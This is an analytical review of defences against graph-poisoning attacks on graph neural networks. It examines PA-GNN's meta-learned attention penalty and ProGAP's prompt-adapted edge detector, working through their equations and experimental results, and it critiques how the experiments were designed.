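$$\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta_i') = \left(I - \gamma\,\nabla^2 L_i(\theta)\right)\nabla L_i(\theta_i').$$

The matrix of second derivatives, $\nabla^2 L_i$, makes this slow to compute. Finn and colleagues found that leaving it out sped up the calculation by about a third and still gave 48.1% accuracy on the photographs.

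### Meta-gradients for attack and for defence

Metattack also differentiates through training, and *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* cites MAML as a related use of the idea. The attacker computes how the loss after training depends on the graph and changes the graph to increase that loss, whereas MAML keeps the graphs fixed and adjusts the starting weights to reduce the loss after training. In PA-GNN, the defender first runs Metattack to produce training examples, then runs MAML to learn from them.

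The difference also explains why ignoring second derivatives is harmless in MAML but severely weakens Metattack. In MAML, the factor in brackets becomes $I$, which still passes on the gradient at the adapted weights. In Metattack, the graph influences the trained weights only through the gradients of the training loss. Ignoring how those gradients change with the graph removes that influence altogether, which is why the variant that does so did less damage than DICE.

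### The training algorithm

PA-GNN treats each auxiliary graph as one task, whose loss $L_i$ is the full loss with the penalty included. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The defender runs Metattack on each auxiliary graph $G_i$ and records the adversarial edges as $P_i$. This happens once, before any training.
2. The defender divides the labelled nodes of each auxiliary graph at random into two equal groups, a support set $S_i$ and a query set $Q_i$.
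3. Starting from the shared weights $\theta$, a copy of the network adapts to each graph by gradient descent, using the labels in $S_i$. Tang and colleagues took five steps.
4. The defender computes the loss of each adapted copy using the labels in $Q_i$, adds up the losses, and updates $\theta$ to reduce the total.
5. The defender repeats steps 2 to 4 until accuracy on held-out nodes stops improving.
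6. The network trains on the target graph from the final $\theta$, with the classification loss $L_c$ alone.

Metattack's memory use limits the size of the auxiliary graphs, and the larger Yelp graphs are already close to the most an ordinary graphics card can handle. A defender with bigger clean graphs could split them into smaller ones, as Tang and colleagues did with PubMed and Reddit.

The query set tests whether each adapted copy can classify nodes whose labels it did not use while adapting, which discourages starting points that lead to memorisation. Tang and colleagues found that drawing new support and query sets in every round improved the results. However, the algorithm splits only the labelled nodes, not the edges, so the penalty in step 4 uses the same adversarial edges as the penalty in step 3. Meta-training rewards the network for classifying new nodes, but does not directly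 test whether it can recognise new adversarial edges within a graph. The network has to learn the general pattern from the variety of the auxiliary graphs, of which there may be only two.

The last step drops the penalty because the defender has no list of adversarial edges for the target graph. What the network has learned about such edges must therefore survive fine-tuning, which can change every weight. Tang and colleagues expect it to survive because MAML produces weights that need only a few steps to adapt. But the copies adapt with the penalty during meta-training, whereas the network adapts without it on the target graph. Meta-training therefore doesn't train the network to keep giving adversarial edges low scores while it learns from node labels alone. Using only $L_c$ in step 3 and the full loss in step 4 would match the last step more closely, because the update to $\theta$ would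 then depend on whether the scores stayed low.

Fine-tuning a whole network also carries the general risks of overfitting and catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases earlier learning (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge*). Their defence, ProGAP, avoids both by freezing its edge detector before applying it to the target graph.

### How much attention adversarial edges lose

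Tang and colleagues measured the scores on a poisoned target graph after fine-tuning. Training with the penalty lowered the mean score of genuine edges from 12.63 to 4.76 and that of adversarial edges from 12.80 to 3.86. Adversarial edges therefore went from 0.17 above genuine ones to 0.90 below them. The general fall in scores has no effect because the softmax depends only on the differences between them.

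Suppose a node has four genuine and two adversarial neighbours, all with exactly the mean scores, and leave out the node itself. The adversarial neighbours' combined share of the attention is then

$$\frac{2e^{12.80}}{4e^{12.63} + 2e^{12.80}} \approx 0.37 \ \text{ without the penalty}, \qquad \frac{2e^{3.86}}{4e^{4.76} + 2e^{3.86}} \approx 0.17 \ \text{ with it}.$$

A plain average would give adversarial edges 33% of the weight, so attention without the penalty was slightly worse than no attention. If genuine neighbours have the value +1 and adversarial ones −1, the penalty raises the weighted average from 0.26 to 0.66. An attacker would need four false neighbours to make the average negative without the penalty, and ten with it.

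Real scores vary around these means. Tang and colleagues' plots show them ranging from roughly 0 to 40 without the penalty and 0 to 15 with it, so the two kinds of edge overlap heavily when their means differ by only 0.90. The exponential also gives a few high scores a disproportionate effect. If the two adversarial neighbours in the example had scores of 1.86 and 5.86, their mean would still be 3.86, but their combined share would be 43% instead of 17%, almost all of it from one edge. The penalty acts on average scores, so individual adversarial edges can still keep a large share. PA-GNN therefore reduces the influence of adversarial edges on the whole, but it does not find and remove them.

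### The gap and the margin

The measured gap of 0.90 is less than a hundredth of the margin $\eta = 100$. The defence needs a gap far smaller than 100, as the example of the same node with four genuine and two adversarial neighbours shows.

| Gap between mean scores | Adversarial share of attention |
|---|---|
| −0.17 (measured without the penalty) | 37% |
| 0 | 33% |
| 0.90 (measured with the penalty) | 17% |
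| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 0.3% |
| 100 | about $2 \times 10^{-42}$% |

A gap of 5 would already make the adversarial edges almost irrelevant, but with a margin of 100, the penalty keeps falling until the gap reaches 100. The penalty can also outweigh the classification loss. With $\lambda = 1$, widening the gap by 1 reduces the total loss by 1, while going from random guessing between two classes to perfect classification reduces it by only 0.69.

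The small gap on the target could have several causes. The network may never have reached a large gap on the auxiliary graphs, perhaps because the scores cannot separate the edges any better without harming classification. It may have separated those edges well but failed to recognise the different ones in the target. Or it may have separated the target's edges well at first, then lost much of that separation during fine-tuning without the penalty. The reported means cover only the target after fine-tuning, so they are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Measuring the gap on the auxiliary graphs, and on the target before fine-tuning, would settle this.

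Another result hints that the gap was larger during meta-training. Tang and colleagues varied $\eta$ and $\lambda$ and found that accuracy was stable over a middle range but fell at extremely large values of both. Raising a cap that the gap never reaches has no effect, so if raising $\eta$ alone reduced accuracy, the gap on the auxiliary graphs must sometimes have reached the lower caps. Most of the gap would then have been lost in the transfer to the target graph. This evidence is weak, because a large $\lambda$ could explain much of the fall in accuracy.

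### What the attention score can recognise

The form of the attention score may also keep the gap small. Adversarial edges stand out because they join nodes that do not belong together, but Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, proved that a GAT cannot score neighbours by how well they match the node that receives their information. Splitting the vector $a$ into two halves, $a_1$ for node $i$ and $a_2$ for its neighbour $j$, shows why:

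$$e_{ij} = \text{LeakyReLU}(r_i + s_j), \qquad r_i = a_1^\top W h_i, \qquad s_j = a_2^\top W h_j.$$

The term $r_i$ is the same for all of node $i$'s neighbours, and LeakyReLU never changes the order of two numbers. The neighbours' ranking therefore depends only on $s_j$, which does not depend on node $i$, so any two neighbours are ranked in the same order at every node they share.

Suppose that in a Yelp graph $s_j$ is 2 for restaurants and 1 for other places, the scores are positive, and an attacker joins a restaurant to a shop. At the restaurant, the shop receives 37% of the weight of a genuine restaurant neighbour, as the defender would want, but at the shop, the false restaurant neighbour receives 2.7 times the weight of another shop, so attention makes the attack worse. GNNGuard avoids this problem by comparing the features at the two ends of each edge.

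Several heads help somewhat, since each can rank the nodes differently, but within a head the same ranking still applies everywhere. The second layer has more information because its input representations already include information from the neighbours. A node that an attack has connected to several classes may have an unusual representation, and the network can learn to give such nodes less weight. PA-GNN can therefore learn which kinds of nodes tend to be endpoints of adversarial edges. This helps against attacks that keep using the same kinds of nodes, but it is weaker evidence than a mismatch between an edge's two endpoints.

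The split into $r_i$ and $s_j$ also affects the attention example. The penalty compares scores across the whole graph, whereas the softmax compares only the neighbours of one node. When the scores are positive, $r_i$ cancels in the softmax. Training can therefore reduce the penalty partly by lowering $r_i$ at nodes that attackers often target. This lowers the scores of both genuine and adversarial edges at those nodes, so their attention shares stay the same. The adversarial share of 17% assumes that the whole 0.90 gap comes from $s_j$. If half of the gap came from $r_i$, the share would be 24%.

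Brody and colleagues proposed a small change, called GATv2, that removes the restriction. It applies the vector $a$ after the nonlinear function instead of before it:

$$e_{ij} = a^\top\,\text{LeakyReLU}\left(W\left[h_i \,\|\, h_j\right]\right).$$

The score can now depend on the combination of the two nodes. In an artificial task, each node had to find the one neighbour whose attribute matched its own and copy that neighbour's value. A GAT with one head could not learn even the training examples. With eight heads, it learned them but did poorly on new graphs. GATv2 solved the task perfectly with a single head.

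When random false edges were added to two larger graphs before training, GATv2's accuracy fell less than GAT's as the number of false edges grew. Random edges are a much milder test than the edges Metattack adds, and neither model was trained with a penalty that taught it which edges to discount. PA-GNN's penalty only requires a score for each edge, so a defender could use it with GATv2's scores without changing the training algorithm.

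## What the PA-GNN experiments show

Tang and colleagues tested PA-GNN on four sets of graphs. For PubMed and Reddit, they cut one large graph into five pieces with no nodes in common, poisoned one piece as the target and kept the other four as clean auxiliary graphs. For the two Yelp sets, each graph covers a different city. In Yelp-Small, the target is Cleveland and the auxiliary graphs are Madison, Mississauga and Glendale. In Yelp-Large, the target is Toronto, with Charlotte and Phoenix as auxiliary graphs. They chose Toronto as the target because it is in a different country from the other two, which should make transfer harder.

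The PA-GNN paper describes the division of PubMed and Reddit as random, but the pieces cannot be random sets of nodes. If they were, a piece with 1,061 of PubMed's 19,717 nodes would have about 130 edges, whereas the average piece has 2,614. The division must have kept neighbours together, so each PubMed piece still looks like a small citation network.

### The competing models

Tang and colleagues compared PA-GNN with two ordinary GNNs, the GCN and the GAT, and with three defences. The first defence is the similarity filter of Wu and colleagues, using cosine similarity instead of Jaccard similarity when the features are not sparse. The second, RGCN, represents each node by a normal distribution instead of a single vector and gives less weight to features with high variance, to absorb the effect of false edges. The third, VPN, trains on several versions of the graph in which edges also join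 nodes two or more steps apart, so that a node's immediate neighbours matter less.

Every model had two layers of 64 hidden units and was trained on labels for 10% of the target graph's nodes, or about 106 nodes on PubMed. Only PA-GNN also used the auxiliary graphs. Metattack changed up to 30% of the target graph's edges, or about 780 edges on PubMed and 27,000 on Yelp-Small. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs, on the clean target graph and with 30% of its edges changed.

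| Model | PubMed, 0% | PubMed, 30% | Reddit, 0% | Reddit, 30% | Yelp-Small, 0% | Yelp-Small, 30% | Yelp-Large, 0% | Yelp-Large, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 77.81 | 67.13 | 96.33 | 80.92 | 87.27 | 68.55 | 84.21 | 78.64 |
| GAT | 74.28 | 65.47 | 93.81 | 81.27 | 86.22 | 70.58 | 84.73 | 77.81 |
| Similarity filter | 73.69 | 73.65 | 95.22 | 81.17 | 86.53 | 69.31 | 84.54 | 78.05 |
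| RGCN | 77.81 | 66.89 | 93.15 | 76.42 | 88.19 | 73.30 | 85.09 | 77.74 |
| VPN | 77.92 | 66.53 | 95.91 | 80.85 | 86.05 | 70.13 | 84.36 | 79.22 |
| PA-GNN | 82.92 | 75.47 | 95.80 | 84.45 | 86.53 | 76.20 | 84.98 | 81.48 |

PA-GNN was the most accurate model in 20 of the 21 combinations of dataset and attack rate. The exception was Reddit at 5%, where the similarity filter reached 95.14% and PA-GNN 94.35%. PA-GNN's largest advantage over a GCN came at a low attack rate. On Yelp-Small, changing 5% of the edges lowered the GCN's accuracy by almost 13 points and PA-GNN's by only 0.2. PA-GNN's lead over RGCN on the same graph shrank to two to three points at rates of 20% and above.

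### Robustness and starting accuracy

The table gives PA-GNN's lead in accuracy, in percentage points, before and after the attack. Comparing the two shows whether PA-GNN is more accurate under attack because it resists the attack or because it was already ahead before it.

| Target | Over GCN, 0% | Over GCN, 30% | Over GAT, 0% | Over GAT, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 5.1 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 10.0 |
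| Reddit | −0.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Yelp-Small | −0.7 | 7.7 | 0.3 | 5.6 |
| Yelp-Large | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 3.7 |

On PubMed, more than half of PA-GNN's lead over the GCN existed before any attack on the graph, probably because PA-GNN had extra labelled data. The four auxiliary graphs gave it about 1,700 more labelled nodes, sixteen times as many as the target graph provided, from the same citation network and with the same three classes.

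The GAT is the closer comparison because PA-GNN has the same architecture. PA-GNN's lead over the GAT grew by only 1.4 points on PubMed and 1.2 on Reddit. On the two Yelp targets, the two models started with almost equal scores, so nearly all of PA-GNN's final lead comes from robustness. The Yelp results are therefore better evidence for the defence, even though the cities resemble each other less than pieces of one graph do.

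On PubMed, the similarity filter's accuracy stayed between 73.5% and 73.9% at every rate, which suggests that it deleted nearly all of the inserted edges, along with many useful genuine ones. By this measure it was far more robust than PA-GNN, whose lead over it shrank from 9.2 points on the clean graph to 1.8 at 30%. If PA-GNN had kept losing accuracy at the same pace, the filter would have overtaken it before 40%. The filter also had no auxiliary labels to learn from, so the comparison does not show that PA-GNN handles PubMed's false edges better than a fixed rule does.

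On the other three targets, the filter lost nearly as much accuracy as the GCN or slightly more. Tang and colleagues attribute its success on PubMed to that dataset's sparse features, and argue that elsewhere feature similarity is too weak to identify genuine edges. A defender who does not know in advance whether feature similarity will work has some reason to prefer a method that learns from examples.

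### Nettack and random edges

In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues ran Nettack on 500 nodes of the target graph and split them into training, validation and test sets in a 1:2:7 ratio. The adversarial edges in the auxiliary graphs still came only from Metattack, so PA-GNN had to recognise edges from an attack it had not trained on.

| Target | GCN | GAT | Similarity filter | RGCN | VPN | PA-GNN |
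|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 74.25 | 73.83 | 73.02 | 74.75 | 74.00 | 79.57 |
| Yelp-Large | 71.97 | 71.12 | 74.83 | 77.01 | 72.09 | 82.28 |

PA-GNN led the next best model by about five points on both graphs. Poisoning lowered its accuracy on Yelp-Large by 2.7 points, compared with 12.2 points for the GCN.

These accuracies probably refer to the attacked nodes alone. The 500 attacked nodes make up about 3% of Yelp-Large, so misclassifying all of them would lower accuracy over the whole graph by only about three points, unless the attack also harmed many other nodes. If the accuracies do cover only attacked nodes, the test set had about 350 nodes, and a five-point lead is 17 or 18 nodes. Nettack did much less damage here than in the experiments of Zügner and colleagues, where a GCN misclassified almost every target after a direct attack.

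Tang and colleagues conclude that PA-GNN does not depend on the attack that supplied its training edges. Their result supports this only for similar attacks, because Nettack and Metattack use the same surrogate model and favour the same kind of edge.

The third attack picked random pairs of nodes on PubMed and Yelp-Small, connecting those that were unconnected and disconnecting the rest. Almost all pairs in a sparse graph are unconnected, so almost every change added an edge, and at the highest rate, 100%, the graph had about twice as many edges as before. Tang and colleagues report that PA-GNN again outperformed the other models, while the GAT did poorly. This is some evidence that the learned penalty works against more than the specific pairs Metattack tends to select. On PubMed, though, PA-GNN started with higher accuracy, which would have kept it ahead at lower rates even if the penalty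 had not helped.

### Which parts of the method matter

Tang and colleagues removed parts of PA-GNN one at a time and repeated the Metattack experiment on Reddit. The first variant removes the penalty by setting $\lambda$ to zero. The second replaces meta-learning with ordinary pre-training, in which the network trains on all the attacked auxiliary graphs together and then fine-tunes on the target graph. The third, joint training, also includes the target graph in the first stage. The last uses no auxiliary graphs and instead attacks the poisoned target graph a second time to obtain labelled adversarial edges. The table also includes the plain GAT for comparison.

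| Variant | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PA-GNN | 95.80 | 92.16 | 88.44 | 84.45 |
| Ordinary pre-training | 96.72 | 89.79 | 85.41 | 82.14 |
| No penalty | 95.25 | 90.45 | 86.66 | 81.53 |
| Joint training | 96.63 | 88.62 | 84.65 | 81.20 |
| Second attack on the target | 77.11 | 71.18 | 64.86 | 61.08 |
| GAT, target graph only | 93.81 | 89.88 | 85.43 | 81.27 |

On Reddit, ordinary pre-training used the same auxiliary graphs and labels as the full method. It was almost three points more accurate than the GAT on the clean target graph, but only 0.1 points more accurate on average over the six attack rates. So extra labelled data on Reddit improves accuracy before an attack but does little for robustness.

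On average, the penalty and meta-learning also helped much more together than separately. Under attack, meta-learning alone beat the GAT by 0.7 points and the penalty alone by 0.1, while the two together beat it by 2.8. This fits the reasoning behind the design, since the penalty is useful only if its effect survives fine-tuning. The combined gain is still modest, as expected from the small gap in attention scores.

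At five of the six rates, the version without the penalty beat ordinary pre-training by 0.3 to 1.3 points, but at 30% it scored 81.53% against 82.14%. The 30% result contradicts Tang and colleagues' statement that this version consistently outperformed ordinary pre-training and joint training on attacked graphs, which they present as evidence that meta-learning helps even by itself. Meta-learning alone seems to help a little at moderate rates, but these results don't show that it helps against the strongest attack.

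These variants ran only on Reddit. The only comparable result from another dataset concerns the penalty. At a rate of 10%, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 improved accuracy on both PubMed and Reddit. Nobody has measured how much each part contributes on the Yelp cities, where PA-GNN's robustness was most impressive.

### Why a second attack on the same graph fails

The variant that got its example adversarial edges by attacking the poisoned graph again performed by far the worst. At a 30% perturbation rate, its accuracy was about 20 points below that of an undefended GCN. This method would be the most convenient, because it requires no other graphs.

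Tang and colleagues attribute the failure to the edges from the first attack, which this variant treats as clean. At a rate of 30%, the first attack changes about 4,500 edges in an average Reddit graph. If all these changes are insertions, the 19,400 edges the defender labels as genuine include 4,500 adversarial ones, or 23%. The second attack selects the same kind of edge as the first, so the network is trained on very similar edges under both labels. The penalty may even raise the scores of some adversarial edges from the first attack, since it rewards a high mean score across all edges labelled as genuine.

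Wrong labels can explain only a small part of the failure, however, because the variant reached only 77.11% accuracy when the target graph was clean. There was no first attack in that case, so every edge labelled as genuine was genuine. As the attack rate rose to 30%, the variant's accuracy fell by 16.0 points, about as much as the undefended GCN's (15.4 points).

Most of the harm probably comes from the second attack. PA-GNN's auxiliary graphs also contain adversarial edges, but the network finishes its training on the target graph, to which the defender has added no adversarial edges. A network trained on a re-attacked target learns to classify the target's nodes from neighbourhoods that the defender has just corrupted. Meta-learning on a single graph also cannot separate what adversarial edges have in common from the peculiarities of that graph.

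The result does not rule out every defence that trains on attacks against its own graph, because GOOD-AT and GPR-GAE do this successfully when the training graph is clean. Both train a separate model on the added edges, so a classifier never has to learn from them.

### How far the results reach

The pieces of PubMed and Reddit are close to ideal auxiliary graphs because they share the target's source, features, classes and linking patterns. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes PA-GNN as a method for auxiliary graphs that share the target's data distribution. Tang and colleagues suggest broader uses, such as using a physics citation network to help protect a data-mining citation network. They also mention Facebook and Twitter, and Yelp and Foursquare, as pairs of similar networks, but their experiments include no such pair. Even the graphs of different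 Yelp cities come from the same website and use the same method of building edges and the same word vectors.

In *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020) describe PA-GNN's need for additional graphs from a similar domain as its drawback. Their defence, Pro-GNN, does not need them. Two of the Pro-GNN researchers, Xianfeng Tang and Suhang Wang, also worked on PA-GNN.

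The attacks were also mild compared with those in other experiments. Metattack at a 25% rate lowered a GCN's accuracy by more than 35 points on the reduced Cora, but in the PA-GNN experiments the same rate lowered it by 9 points on PubMed, 13 on Reddit and 18 on Yelp-Small. It is unknown how accurate PA-GNN would be under poisoning that makes an ordinary model almost useless. Metattack generated the adversarial edges for both PA-GNN's training and its main test, and the newer GraD and MetaDist do more damage with the same number of edges. None of the three attacks used information about PA-GNN to choose edges.

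The graphs are also small, averaging about 15,800 nodes in the largest set. The reported precision is somewhat misleading. PA-GNN's standard deviation over ten runs on PubMed was between 0.07 and 0.42 points. If each run had drawn a new set of 743 test nodes from the 1,061, that alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. The ten runs therefore probably repeated the training on a single division of the nodes. If so, the small deviations are weak evidence of how PA-GNN would do with other labelled nodes or another piece of PubMed. Ngo and colleagues identify fixed divisions as a common source of bias in this field and cite earlier work in which the choice of division changed the ranking of models.

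### The missing re-tests

There is no known independent re-test of PA-GNN, although a less prominent paper may contain one. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* lists PA-GNN among 49 published defences but does not attack PA-GNN itself. It sorts the defences into categories and attacks one or two from most categories. From PA-GNN's category, which contains defences that change how the network trains, it attacks GRAND, which trains on randomly altered copies of the features. GRAND does not learn from other graphs, so its results under attack reveal little about PA-GNN.

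Xue and colleagues had an even stronger reason to include PA-GNN, since their defence, ProGAP, also transfers knowledge from clean graphs, but it is not among the eight defences they compared with ProGAP. Published accuracies cannot replace this missing comparison, because Tang and colleagues' PubMed target graph has about a twentieth of the nodes of the full network, and Ngo and colleagues found that differences in set-up can distort a comparison completely.

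All the evidence for PA-GNN comes from its designers, Tang and colleagues. They have released their code and processed graphs, so others could repeat the experiments. The most informative new experiment would also train competing models on the auxiliary graphs, especially for PubMed, where it is hardest to separate the effect of PA-GNN's extra labels from its robustness.

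## Training one edge detector and adapting it to new graphs with prompts

PA-GNN uses one network both to discount adversarial edges and to classify nodes, so training on the target graph can undo what the network has learned about edges. ProGAP, by Xue and colleagues, uses a separate model for each task. The defender trains an edge detector once, on a large clean graph to which an attack has added edges, and then freezes its weights. On each new graph, the defender adjusts the detector's input by adding small trained vectors, called prompts, to the features of some nodes. The detector then removes suspicious edges, and the defender trains a classifier on the remaining graph.

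### Graph prompts

The idea comes from language models, where rewording the input is a cheap alternative to retraining the model. A graph prompt changes a graph before it enters a frozen GNN. In the notation of *Does Graph Prompt Work?* (2024), $F_{\theta^*}$ is the frozen model and $P_\omega$ is a prompt function with trainable parameters $\omega$. Training looks for

$$\min_\omega\ L\left(F_{\theta^*}(P_\omega(G))\right),$$

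where $L$ is the loss on the new task. The simplest method, GPF, adds the same trained vector to the features of every node. Another, All-in-One, attaches a small trained graph. On Cora, a GPF prompt consists of 1,433 numbers, whereas the first layer of a GCN with 64 hidden units has 91,712 weights. Having so little to train reduces the risk of overfitting when labels are scarce.

### Training the detector

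The defender runs a projected gradient attack on the clean source graph and labels each edge, with $\ell_{uv} = 1$ for an original edge and $\ell_{uv} = 0$ for an inserted one. The detector computes two scores for each edge. For the structural score, a GCN computes a representation $z_u$ of every node from the attacked graph. A few further layers then turn the representations and original features of both endpoints into a number between 0 and 1:

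$$t_{uv} = g\left([z_u \,\|\, x_u \,\|\, z_v \,\|\, x_v]\right).$$

The original features are there because false edges distort the representations. The other score is the cosine similarity of the two nodes' features, $s_{uv}$. A trained weight $\alpha$ combines them, and the detector minimises the cross-entropy between the result and the labels:

$$d_{uv} = \alpha\, t_{uv} + (1-\alpha)\, s_{uv}, \qquad L_{\text{pre}} = -\sum_{(u,v)} \left[\ell_{uv}\log d_{uv} + (1-\ell_{uv})\log(1-d_{uv})\right].$$

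A high $d_{uv}$ therefore means an edge is probably genuine. Xue and colleagues describe $t_{uv}$ as the probability that the edge is adversarial, but the two scores would then counteract each other.

The similarity score directly compares the two nodes an edge connects, which PA-GNN's attention score cannot do. The projected gradient edges used for training do little harm to a retrained GCN, but the same is true of the random edges used to train GPR-GAE.

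### Choosing which nodes get a prompt

Xue and colleagues argue that attacks concentrate on nodes with few neighbours and on nodes that differ from their neighbours. To find these nodes in the target graph, the defender first measures how similar linked nodes are on average:

$$H = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(u,v)\in E} \cos(x_u, x_v).$$

A node belongs to the low-degree set $S_d$ or the low-similarity set $S_s$ if it falls far enough below the average:

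$$S_d = \{u : |N(u)| < \mu_d - H\sigma_d\}, \qquad S_s = \Big\{u : \frac{1}{|N(u)|}\sum_{v\in N(u)} \cos(x_u,x_v) < \mu_s - H\sigma_s\Big\}.$$

Here $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the degrees, and $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are those of the nodes' average similarity to their neighbours. Suppose the mean degree is 4 and the standard deviation is 5. If $H$ is 0.2, the degree threshold is 3, so $S_d$ contains the nodes with one or two neighbours. If $H$ is 0.7, the threshold is 0.5, so $S_d$ contains no node that has neighbours.

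The defender has to compute all this from the poisoned graph, so an attack that adds edges can hide its targets from the degree rule. A node with two genuine neighbours that gains three false ones has a degree of 5, above the threshold of 3. The similarity rule may still catch it if the false neighbours' features differ from its own.

Since a GNN spreads damage from a node to its neighbours, the defender then calculates what share of each node's edges lead to nodes outside $S_d$. A node receives the degree prompt if this share is below a set threshold, and the similarity prompt follows the same rule with $S_s$. Taken literally, this rule gives prompts to nodes with enough vulnerable neighbours, whether or not the nodes are vulnerable themselves. For example, a node with only two neighbours gets no degree prompt if both neighbours have many edges.

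### Removing edges and training the classifier

ProGAP has two prompts, $p_d$ and $p_s$, each as long as a node's feature vector. A node can receive neither, one or both, with trained weights $w_n$:

$$x_u^* = x_u + \sum_n w_n\, p_n.$$

The frozen detector scores every edge again using the new features, and the defender removes each edge whose score is below a threshold.

A prompt can change the similarity score between two documents. For example, if two documents contain two words each and share one, their cosine similarity is 0.5. If the shared word is common throughout the collection, sharing it is weak evidence that the documents belong together. A prompt that subtracts this word from both lowers their similarity to 0, while one that adds a new word to both raises it to 0.67. But all nodes that need a given prompt share the same vector, so training cannot correct one edge at a time.

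The defender trains the prompts and the classifier together on the target graph's labelled nodes. To get more labels, the defender trains a plain neural network that ignores edges and adds its most confident predictions. As in PA-GNN's last step, nothing in the target graph marks which edges are adversarial.

Xue and colleagues state that the gradient of the classification loss reaches the prompts. A fixed threshold would normally prevent this, because a tiny change to an edge's score leaves the same edges in place and the loss unchanged. The gradient could still reach the prompts if the classifier also used the prompted features, or if the remaining edges kept their scores as weights, but Xue and colleagues do not specify whether their method does either.

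### Graphs with different features

The detector's input includes the features of both nodes, so every graph must have the same number of features per node. PubMed has 500, while Song and colleagues list 1,433 for Cora, 2,879 for Cora-ML and 3,703 for CiteSeer. Xue and colleagues do not explain how a detector trained on PubMed can process the other three graphs, although their released code may show how. A common solution is to compress every graph's features to the same length with a singular value decomposition.

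The graphs' feature vectors must have the same length, and their entries must also mean similar things. PubMed's articles are about diabetes and Cora's are about machine learning, so the same position in the two feature vectors can stand for unrelated words. This problem affects the structural score but not the similarity score, which only compares nodes within one graph.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *GraphGLOW*, describe one way to solve it. Their method also trains a model on several source graphs and freezes it before using it on a target, but it uses no attacks and no labelled adversarial edges. The shared model, called a structure learner, estimates how useful a link between any two nodes would be for classification. If $z_u$ and $z_v$ are the nodes' representations, the weight of the link is

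$$\alpha_{uv} = \delta\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{sim}\left(w_k^1 \odot z_u,\ w_k^2 \odot z_v\right)\right),$$

where $\delta$ maps the average to a number between 0 and 1, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the vectors $w_k^1$ and $w_k^2$ are trainable. Every graph has its own GNN, whose first layer converts that graph's features into representations of a standard length before they reach the structure learner. Training minimises the total classification loss over the source graphs. On the target, the defender trains only a new GNN.

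With its structure learner trained on Facebook social networks, GraphGLOW reached 83.2% accuracy on Cora and 73.8% on CiteSeer, compared with 81.6% and 71.6% for a GCN. Training the structure learner on the target graph gave 83.5% and 73.9%, so transferring it from a very different kind of graph lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points. This supports ProGAP's premise that knowledge about useful edges can transfer between graphs.

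GraphGLOW's main robustness test randomly deleted 10% to 50% of the edges but inserted no false ones, so it is not evidence of robustness to poisoning. GraphGLOW also mixes its learned links with the original graph instead of replacing it, so false edges would still carry information to the classifier.

### Results with a detector trained on PubMed

Xue and colleagues name eight competing defences. Their main comparison includes six of them and a plain GCN. The other two, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC, appear only in the tests of adaptive attacks. Soft-Median-GDC replaces the average over neighbours with a kind of median. Among the six, HANG-quad passes information between nodes in a way modelled on a physical system that conserves energy, and GADC uses an aggregation step designed to withstand worst-case changes to the graph.

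The table gives ProGAP's accuracy in percent with a detector trained on PubMed. The attack rates of 25% and 50% are high. At 50%, the GraD attack reduced an undefended GCN's accuracy from 73.2% to 38.3% on CiteSeer and from 83.9% to 29.8% on Cora-ML.

| Graph and attack | GCN-SVD | Jaccard filtering | GNNGuard | HANG-quad | GADC | GPR-GAE | ProGAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, clean | 77.8 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 81.1 | 79.6 | 66.1 | 80.5 |
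| Cora, Metattack 25% | 63.9 | 64.6 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 73.7 | 65.4 | 77.4 |
| Cora, Metattack 50% | 44.1 | 48.3 | 35.7 | 62.3 | 68.2 | 65.2 | 77.3 |
| Cora, GraD 50% | 52.9 | 51.8 | 34.0 | 62.6 | 68.9 | 65.6 | 75.0 |
| CiteSeer, clean | 68.6 | 73.7 | 73.7 | 63.2 | 72.8 | 65.2 | 73.2 |
| CiteSeer, Metattack 25% | 61.5 | 61.4 | 57.6 | 63.7 | 68.9 | 65.5 | 70.9 |
| CiteSeer, Metattack 50% | 52.0 | 48.7 | 43.8 | 61.9 | 61.0 | 65.0 | 69.7 |
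| CiteSeer, GraD 50% | 56.1 | 47.0 | 40.4 | 62.7 | 60.2 | 64.8 | 68.7 |
| Cora-ML, clean | 81.3 | 84.5 | 85.4 | 73.2 | 78.9 | 74.8 | 82.0 |
| Cora-ML, Metattack 25% | 74.7 | 62.6 | 59.4 | 73.0 | 77.0 | 72.2 | 78.6 |
| Cora-ML, Metattack 50% | 46.4 | 41.9 | 41.4 | 72.8 | 69.9 | 72.1 | 77.3 |
| Cora-ML, GraD 50% | 43.6 | 35.4 | 34.5 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 72.3 | 75.9 |

ProGAP beat all six defences on all three graphs by 1.6 to 9.2 points against Metattack and GraD at both rates. Its lead must come mostly from robustness, because it was slightly less accurate than the best competitor on every clean graph. Unlike PA-GNN's auxiliary graphs, ProGAP's detector gives the classifier no additional node labels.

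The graphs in this table differ only moderately, since all four are citation networks. Transferring detectors trained on networks of products sold together is a harder test, and most of those detectors also beat the other defences.

### Checking the reported wins

Xue and colleagues report that ProGAP came first in 22 of 28 "adversarial settings". Four of these are clean graphs, none of which ProGAP won, so it came first in 22 of the 24 settings with an attack, which is a better result than the paper claims. However, the count uses the best result in each setting from three detectors trained on PubMed and two product networks. A defender would have to choose one detector without seeing the test results.

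Four of the wins are on PubMed, where one of the three detectors was trained on the clean version of the target graph. That detector's results on PubMed do not show transfer between graphs, and a defender who had the clean graph would not need to repair the poisoned one. The four wins still count, because a detector trained on a product network also won in each of those settings. Both losses were also on PubMed, where GPR-GAE was the most accurate defence at a rate of 25% under both Metattack and GraD.

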